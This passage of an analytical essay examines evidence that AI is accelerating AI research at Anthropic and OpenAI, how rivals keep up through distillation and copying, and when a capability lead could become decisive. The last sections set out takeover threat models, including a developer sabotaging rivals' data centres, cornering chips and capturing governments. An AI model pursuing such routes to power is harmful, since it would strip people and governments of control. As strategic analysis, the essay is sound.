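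This comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't mean that China has 7% of America's compute. By August 2026, Horinger held only about 11% of the chips Huawei had sold of the type that site mainly uses, and developers can spread their work over several sites. Total production is a better guide to the gap between the countries. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. By 2028, Huawei's output could be only about 1% of Nvidia's if it can't get foreign memory chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A compute bottleneck would therefore give American developers as a group a more secure lead over Chinese developers than it would give any one American developer over the others.

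## Is AI research already accelerating?

In autumn 2026, outside evaluators reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI published its own figures. Progress has sped up at Anthropic, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. It is much harder to tell whether progress would keep speeding up without more chips.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The evaluators came from METR, which published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

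METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

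The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison misleading.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the share is exactly 80%, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the same figure and adds that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

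Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would also have helped show whether the acceleration can last.

Anthropic had made a similar estimate itself. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

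The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Progress crosses it when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

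### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much faster in three steps.

Better algorithms and more training compute both contribute to progress. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. If each used to provide half, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

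Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments hasn't sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that after several months at the new pace, the gain in labour would be about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day.

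Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that METR had previously found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The tenfold figure can't settle the dispute about compute bottlenecks either, because Cotra's calculation assumes a σ of 1, meaning that labour can partly replace experiments at any scale. A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms from ten times the researchers would also fit a σ of 0.71. It is harder to reconcile with a σ of 0.5, which caps the speed-up at twofold. The speed-up at Anthropic is therefore evidence against a severe shortage of experiments, but it can't show what would happen with a thousand times as many researchers.

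### What AI agents can do without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) are changing its researchers' work. Until June, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since records began in January 2025, though the company's compute had grown a lot too.

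OpenAI doesn't expect progress to rise in line with these numbers. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, and thinks compute may matter more later.

The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measures how well the agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

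| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The estimated share of work that agents finished without human intervention varied widely by type, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Spending on AI has also risen. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use were each using more than $7,000 of AI a day. By November, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put top researchers' bills at up to $23,000 a day.

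Anthropic reported that by August its Claude models "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development, with people supervising only at a high level. The figure was under 1% in February, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

Even so, 26% is a long way from full automation. If AI did that share of the work instantly but didn't help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about seven times as fast. AI does help with that work, but METR found that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Bot Mutiny reports that the researchers METR interviewed described "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change.

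### Why a faster pace is not yet self-sustaining

Suppose AI tools triple researchers' productivity and then stop improving. Progress speeds up at first, but researchers also use up easy ideas faster, so the pace drifts back towards what growth in staff and chips can support. AI has to help more and more to sustain the faster pace. Cotra makes this point about Anthropic, where hiring continues at roughly the old rate. In the standard growth model, software can keep improving twice as fast only if research effort also grows twice as fast, so effort that used to triple every year would have to grow ninefold every year.

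A lasting increase in pace is therefore evidence of feedback, but the feedback may still be too weak to sustain acceleration. For instance, if each doubling of software leads to another half a doubling, repeated rounds of feedback turn one doubling from new staff and chips into two. Progress would settle at twice its old pace as long as the company kept adding staff and chips at the usual rate. If the company stopped adding them, progress would slow, because the feedback is only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

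These possibilities would look different on a graph of benchmark scores, but only after some time. The table shows made-up gains on a capability index that used to rise by 7 points every six months.

| Pattern | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually good model, then the old pace | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A burst that fades | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| A lasting faster pace | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
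| Continuing acceleration | 14 | 17 | 20 | 24 |

After a year, the four totals are 21, 26, 28 and 31 points. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace would be 21 to 39 points, which covers all four. After two years, the totals range from 35 to 75 points and would be much easier to tell apart.

Even if the scores kept accelerating, this might be because companies were adding chips or staff faster than before. The most useful evidence would come from a period when a company's compute grew slowly. If its progress still sped up, the feedback would probably be strong enough to sustain itself.

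### One jump, or an effect that is still growing?

METR's data contain some information about the pattern within the year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos, its largest family of models, and an otherwise steady pace, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

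The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted other trend lines to the same data points. A line with a jump at Mythos fit quite well if the pace of progress also rose to 1.63 times its earlier level. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from one unusually large model, but on this fit progress is still faster than before.

Another possibility is that the pace has changed, but not because AI is doing the research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, a comment on METR's report points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. That change came with "reasoning" models, which developers train by trial and error to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited it to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such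 change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from this kind of training a year later.

The unreleased models don't refute this explanation, because it predicts a lasting change in pace rather than a single jump. It does conflict with METR's judgement that AI now causes most of the acceleration, but METR's reasons for that judgement are redacted. The public data alone don't settle the cause, though readers who trust METR's staff to have considered the obvious alternative will lean towards AI.

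Tom Davidson, who co-wrote several of the Forethought forecasts, says METR's report greatly strengthened his expectation that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately strengthened his expectation that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*).

Davidson reaches the second view by splitting the feedback loop into three parts. First, better models have added much more research labour than he expected. Second, the extra labour has sped up research without hitting a strict compute bottleneck. One could appear later, though, and some new algorithms might work only in larger training runs. Third, research effort seems to produce slightly more progress than he thought. If nostalgebraist is right that AI labour had little to do with the speed-up, Davidson would raise this third estimate further, because something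 must have made research more productive. He thinks self-sustaining acceleration "still could go either way". Without it, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### Patel, Naam and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected the resulting burst of progress to produce AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. METR's report was part of his evidence, but he was influenced more by AI's progress in mathematics, where it had gone from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions.

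Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and the philosopher Toby Ord sees little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. But AI companies care mainly about whether a method works. Persistent systems that combine ideas from neighbouring fields could find many useful methods without new theory. Patel's example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier from ideas already available.

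The comparison is weaker for checking results, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while finding out whether a training method works may take a large experiment. In a later discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also grants that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs.

Technology writer Ramez Naam expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI research is harder in practice than benchmarks suggest, that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated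 AI.

Naam published this argument in September, when he saw no signs of acceleration. METR's report undermines that premise, but it does less to weaken his argument about the strength of the feedback. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year. If AI made researchers ten times as productive over those 29 points, it added about 8% to research labour per point. Counting experiments as half of research, that is 4% more research effort per point. The feedback would need to be nearly four times as strong to reach the threshold of roughly 15% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. This calculation assumes that points on the two versions of the index are equivalent, and the latest models may be adding more per point than the average.

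A second essay by Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares forecasts with records of how companies use AI internally. It measures tasks by how long a person would need and looks at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. The gap with OpenAI's data widened between June and October. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of full automation that rely on benchmark tasks, and METR's estimate of the speed-up also relies heavily on benchmarks. But AI can speed up research a great deal by doing short tasks, so Naam's comparison doesn't show that the speed-up is illusory.

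Ege Erdil, whose study of chess programs put the returns to research slightly below 1, takes a position between Patel's and Naam's. In a debate on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that neither considered this a huge difference.

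Erdil and Kokotajlo differ more about what is most likely. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

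## Could rivals keep up even if progress explodes?

When r is above 1, the gap between two isolated developers grows because the one with better software also improves faster. But real developers learn from each other all the time. If they learn quickly enough, AI progress could explode without one leading developer getting far ahead of the others.

### How advances reach rivals

Rivals used to learn of each other's advances mainly through publication. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper, and every rival could build on it. Leading American developers now rarely publish their advances, according to Second Thoughts' 2026 essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Chinese companies still publish many of theirs, and they often release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publication may therefore help the leaders more than the followers.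 Epoch AI points out that companies with the most chips can copy too, so the gap depends on how much more followers learn from the leader than the leader learns from them.

Staff also take ideas with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, as Korinek and Vipra note, and the two companies now compete for first place. But rich companies can outbid poor ones for talent. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

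Rivals can learn a lot just from seeing a product. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in about seven months, even though little information was public. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, arguing that once one developer has shown something is possible, others put far more effort into doing it.

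A rival can also pay to use the leader's AI. Second Thoughts reports that engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, and that several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. If a leader promptly sold access to its best model to everyone, its rivals could use the same AI researchers, and the leader's only remaining advantage in the growth law would be its chips.

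A rival could close the gap at once by stealing the leader's model weights. Stealing an ordinary model would give the rival a good product, but it would still need researchers to improve it. A model that could do AI research would supply those researchers too. A rival with as many chips as the leader could then improve the model just as quickly, while one with a tenth as many could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and would soon fall behind again. Theft therefore becomes more valuable as AI takes over research, especially to rivals with plenty of chips.

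### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Answers that include the reasoning steps are particularly useful, because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the solution.

Distilling a model doesn't take much data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude.

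How much a distilled model learns depends on its size and on the skill. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and 72% on a graduate-level science test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% in mathematics and 62% in science, while one with only 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. Small models can apparently learn a narrow skill from a larger model without matching its breadth of ability.

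Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. The follower still has to do its own large-scale training by trial and error to develop reasoning in many settings. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, and the developer needs its own discoveries to overtake the leader.

Distillation has become a diplomatic dispute. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies say the companies got around geographic restrictions by using a grey market of intermediaries, sharing premium subscriptions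 among teams of developers, and switching automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy and say it made development significantly faster and cheaper.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the distillation allegations groundless on 9 September, according to an article in the state-run *Global Times* (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry defended the practice more than it denied that Chinese companies engage in it.

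It is still unclear how much distillation has helped. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, attributes some of the Chinese companies' progress to it but says that nobody knows how much. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in American export controls, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest. If Anthropic is right, the gap between the two countries depends partly on policy, and could widen if American companies and the government closed these routes.

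### How fast would copying have to be?

The two-developer model needs only one more term to include spillovers. Measure the gap in doublings of software, so that a fourfold lead is a gap of two doublings, and halving the gap leaves a twofold lead. Let s be the rate at which copying closes the gap, as a proportion of its current size. For two developers with equal chips and a small gap between them:

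growth rate of the gap = g × β(r − 1) − s

Here g is the growth rate of the leader's software. The first term is how much the growth law would widen the gap without copying. The gap widens only if this term is larger than s, so an r above 1 is no longer enough for a leader to pull away.

In the earlier example, software at first doubles every six months and each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, which makes β(r − 1) about 0.51. Doubling every six months is a continuous growth rate of 1.39 a year, so without copying the gap would grow at about 0.51 times that rate, or 0.71 a year. To hold the gap level, copying has to be fast enough that it would halve the gap in about a year on its own. If software is improving eight times as fast, that halving time falls to about six weeks.

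The requirement is much weaker if acceleration is weaker. The table shows how quickly copying must halve the gap to stop it from widening.

| Case | Each doubling, relative to the last | Software doubles every 6 months | Software doubles every 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.7 times as long | 12 months | 6 weeks |
| Top of Davidson and Houlden's ranges | 0.74 times as long | 14 months | 7–8 weeks |
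| Davidson and Houlden's central values | 0.97 times as long | 10 years | 15 months |

At the central values, even fairly slow copying would stop acceleration from widening the gap. An explosion would therefore produce a runaway leader only if r were well above 1 or copying were very slow.

Moderate copying can greatly reduce the leader's advantage even in the aggressive example. If copying halves the gap every six months throughout, the advantage shrinks from 1.4-fold at month 3 to 1.3-fold at month 10. The leader then improves too quickly for copying at this rate to keep up, but its advantage is still only about 1.5-fold at month 18, compared with 5.9-fold without copying. If software stops improving at 1,000 times its starting level, the lead peaks at less than threefold instead of 36-fold. Early copying matters so much because it leaves a smaller gap for the later acceleration to magnify.

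Copying does less to limit the lead that opens when one developer automates its research first and suddenly speeds up. In the earlier example, where one developer automated three months before its rival, the lead reached 16-fold. If copying halved the gap every six months, the lead would still reach about tenfold. Halving it every six weeks would limit the lead to about fourfold.

### Would copying speed up too?

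If copying sped up in step with research, a faster pace would no longer favour the leader. Whether the follower kept up would depend only on how much of the gap it closed by copying during each doubling of the leader's software. In the worked example, each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, so the follower would have to close 30% of the gap per doubling. At Davidson and Houlden's central values, it would have to close only about 3%.

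AI researchers could make some kinds of copying much faster. A follower's AI researchers could search public information for clues about a rival's methods, write their own versions and test them. They could also write the questions for distillation, put them to the rival's model and filter the answers. But a follower would have fewer or weaker AI researchers than the leader, and any chips it used to test copied ideas would be unavailable for its own research.

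Rivals probably couldn't hire the leader's researchers much faster than they do now. People take months to change jobs, and if AI does most of the research, they may not understand the most recent discoveries well enough to recreate them at a rival. Clever imitation also wouldn't shorten any training run that a copied discovery required.

A fixed delay of this kind puts a follower further behind as progress accelerates. Today, when software takes about six months to double, a follower that can copy everything the leader knew six weeks ago is only slightly behind. In the worked example, the same follower would be about ten times behind when the leader reached the limit of 1,000 times its starting level, but it would catch up six weeks later.

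### Secrecy and unreleased models

Rivals can't imitate or distil a model they can't use. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. The February version may not have been identical to the one announced. Even after the announcement, outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic first sold the general public a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, in June. Rivals therefore waited about 15 weeks longer than Anthropic's own engineers to use a model at this level. If progress were eight times as fast, 15 weeks would bring as much progress as more than two years at the current pace.

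The delay seems to have been shorter since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable so that anyone can use it. Approved organisations can apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research. Anthropic's engineers still used the new model before its release, including for large software projects that they say would not have been feasible without it.

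A developer would have good reasons to delay releasing its best model during an explosion. Chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time, and chips are already scarce. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic was tightening its limits on customers' use in spring 2026 because demand had outgrown supply. A more capable model might also be more dangerous to release. But a developer that withholds its best model gives up revenue that could pay for more chips, and customers may move to a competitor.

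That last pressure depends on having a close competitor. If a rival is about to release something just as good, a company that keeps its AI model secret loses customers and protects very little. But a leader that is far ahead can keep its best AI model private and still sell the best product on the market. Copying could therefore slow as the gap grows, which would make a large lead harder to close than in the model with a constant s.

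### How close was the race in late 2026?

The leading American developers are very close in capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Anthropic's five-point lead represented about four months of progress. The lead lasted about a week because OpenAI's next model was almost ready when Fable 5.2 came out.

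The race was just as close in June, when ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. But models with similar scores may not be equally useful for research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two November leaders and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

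Chinese models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are several months behind the frontier, and many models belong to both groups. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its index since 2023 has been American. Estimates of the lag for open-weight models come from Epoch AI, the reports listed on its *Open-weight models* page, and Britain's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

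| Models | Ability | Period | Months behind the leader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | General | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | General | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Best open-weight models | General | January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models | Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4 to 7 | Semafor |
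| Best open-weight models | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The stricter test requires an open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older closed model's, while the test behind the four-month figure requires only that the closed model isn't significantly better.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which can differ from the time lead. For example, scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 is about five months behind by this measure, but expects the two fastest-improving Chinese developers to need almost nine months from April to match Mythos Preview.

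A backward-looking lag can shrink while the gap in ability grows. If a follower is 8 points behind a leader that has been improving by 14 points a year, it is about seven months behind. If the leader had instead been improving by 28 points a year and was 10 points ahead, the follower would be only a little over four months behind. So during an explosion, an accurate report that rivals were "only a few months behind" could be very misleading about the gap in ability.

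Current lags also give a rough idea of how fast copying is. Suppose a follower seven months behind would progress half as fast as the leader on its own research alone. If the leader's software doubles every six months, the follower would lose one doubling a year. Copying has to make up that doubling to keep the gap from growing, so it must be fast enough to halve the gap in about ten months on its own. The half-speed assumption is a guess, but if it is roughly right, copying is now just fast enough to hold the gap level in the worked example. At eight times the current pace of progress, copying would be about seven times too slow in that example, but still fast enough at Davidson and Houlden's central values.

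### Does a close race count against the claim?

A near tie between Anthropic and OpenAI is weak evidence against a runaway leader, because the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain acceleration. METR thinks the pace of progress has doubled at Anthropic. If a leader's pace doubled while it kept a three-month lead, its advantage on the index would grow only from 3.5 points to 7. That change would be hard to detect, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 alone runs from 155 to 166.

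Recent trends also don't reliably predict which developer will pull ahead. In July, scaling01 calculated that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by 14. Anyone who extended those trends would have expected Anthropic to be well ahead by November.

The close race makes it less likely that one developer will gain a large lead by automating its research first. If two developers reach similar levels within weeks of each other, they may also automate their research at about the same time. A developer that automated two weeks before an otherwise equal rival, and sped up eightfold, would be only about 1.5 times ahead when the rival followed. A head start of several months, which would produce a much larger lead, seems less plausible between companies that keep overtaking each other, but remains plausible between American and Chinese developers. Epoch AI expects that leading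 companies' ability to run more of the best AI researchers could widen the gap between the two countries' developers in the next few years, even if the gap in chips stays the same.

Public scores may hide a larger private lead or a rival that is closer than it looks. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a competitor took first place on a popular ranking. Companies that time their releases this way will often look tied, whatever unreleased models they have. If both leaders hold back equally good models, public scores show the gap between them accurately but understate their lead over companies that release promptly. scaling01 thinks this happened in July, when Kimi K3 seemed to catch up on several benchmarks while OpenAI and Anthropic had presumably finished training stronger models.

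Epoch AI gives another reason to think that the measured lag of open-weight models is too small. These models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Second Thoughts puts the true Chinese lag at about eight months for a similar reason. Measuring private leads directly would require testing several companies' best internal models on the same date. METR's access to unreleased scores at Anthropic covers only one of those companies.

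## When would a capability lead become decisive?

A large lead in AI capability would not automatically give a developer power over its rivals. To stop a rival from catching up, or to defy its own government, the developer would have to turn its AI's work into weapons, money, political allies or control of computer networks before a rival reached the same level.

### How much power is enough?

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as an edge sufficient for complete world domination, even if its holder never uses it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test that is easier to apply. Under this test, an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, can keep developing its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so. A weapon that would kill most of humanity could therefore be decisive for a terrorist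 group but not for a democratic government, because the government would never use it.

Between nuclear powers, the main obstacle to a decisive lead is retaliation. A country whose missiles survive a first strike can deter a much more advanced opponent. The attacker would have to disable every missile and submarine, kill the leaders who could order a response, or shield its own population. It would also have to succeed on the first attempt, with weapons that nobody had used in a war.

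Even opponents without nuclear weapons can be hard to subdue. In an essay for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States failed to install or keep the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. The essay's most extreme example is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted outsiders. Nobody has much to gain from conquering them, but the example shows that a huge technological gap doesn't let the stronger side impose its will without consequences it would find unacceptable.

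These examples all involve ruling people who resist. They are less relevant to a leader that only wants to stop its rivals from training better AI, which wouldn't require occupying a country. A company that wanted to escape its own government's control might not have to defeat an army either.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would be able to take over the world during a takeoff that resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought that, since industrialisation, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered them. At 10 to 100 times the speed, 30 years of progress would take about 4 months to 3 years, so a lead of that length should be enough, and technology companies quite often have one.

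Christiano replied that a company that kept its inventions to itself would lose revenue and access to other companies' private technology, and would fall behind those that traded. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support an unprofitable company for years, and that spying and leaks depend on people, so they wouldn't speed up as much as research would. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than one that went to war with the United States.

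In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) later explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he says his critics had missed. If everyone starts to innovate ten times as fast, rivals can find what would have been three years' worth of secret ideas at the old pace in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need ten times as many secrets.

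Whether the leading developer could gain a decisive lead depends on where its progress comes from. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and takes 90% from public sources that its rivals can also use. Its lead in ideas then grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive lead if, for example, 30% of the strategically relevant research happened inside one company.

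In the corrected argument, a company's time lead shrinks when the whole world speeds up together, but it can stay constant if the company is secretive and its own AI produces nearly all of its progress, as the lead between two isolated developers does. This supports the idea that a decisive lead is more likely in a software intelligence explosion than in a gradual takeoff, provided that little leaks out.

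The conversion from decades to months is still doubtful. A three-month lead is worth 30 years of industrial-era progress only if the relevant technology advances 120 times as fast as it did then. AI software might advance that fast for a while, but shipyards and missile factories seem much less likely to. When a commenter suggested that the size of the lead in ideas might matter more than its length in time, Kokotajlo agreed there was probably a better way to model it. He had no data showing that the lead a country needs has shrunk as progress has sped up.

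### What could a leader do in three months?

If the follower stays three months behind, it catches up about three months after the leader's software stops improving. How long the leader has to act depends on how large an advantage it needs. The table uses the earlier aggressive example, in which each doubling takes 30% less time than the last.

| Capability lead needed | How long the leader has it |
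|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6 months |
| 6-fold | 3½ months |
| 10-fold | 2½ months |
| 20-fold | 5 weeks |
| 30-fold | 12 days |
| 40-fold | Never |

These times assume that the follower copies nothing. Moderate copying would keep the lead below threefold throughout.

A brief lead rules out plans that need new factories. Pimpale compares routes to a decisive advantage partly by the time and materials they need. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons require a laboratory, but cyberweapons require only a computer. Pimpale expects an actor who wants to dominate to take the first route that works, because waiting gives competitors time to catch up. That route would probably use technology that people already expect within 20 to 50 years.

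The leader might use its first few weeks to lengthen the window by reducing the follower's access to chips. It could try to buy up the supply, persuade a government to seize or block chips, or sabotage the follower's data centres. Under the growth law with λ at 0.6, a follower that lost half its chips would take four and a half months to make the progress that would otherwise have taken its last three months. If it lost 90% of them, it would take a year.

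Sabotage could also end a lead. Pimpale thinks AI development is currently quite vulnerable to cyberattacks and physical attacks, which gives governments a way to stop a foreign project they fear is about to become dominant. The leader would have to hide its progress from other countries or protect its data centres before its AI could help much with either.

A company backed by a state would gain the use of an army, intelligence services and the law. Even without such close ties, companies with a technological lead often lobby for rules that make it harder for others to compete, as Kokotajlo notes. But a government strong enough to protect a company from its rivals could also take it over, and the lead would then belong to the state rather than the developer. In the comments on Katja Grace's reading guide, Christiano wrote that an economically dominant company would be more likely to have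 its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's resources.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical parallel is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was working on one. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the pressure this puts on both sides. The country with the bomb can attack now or lose its advantage, while the country without it can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy its opponent's programme. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack in 1947.

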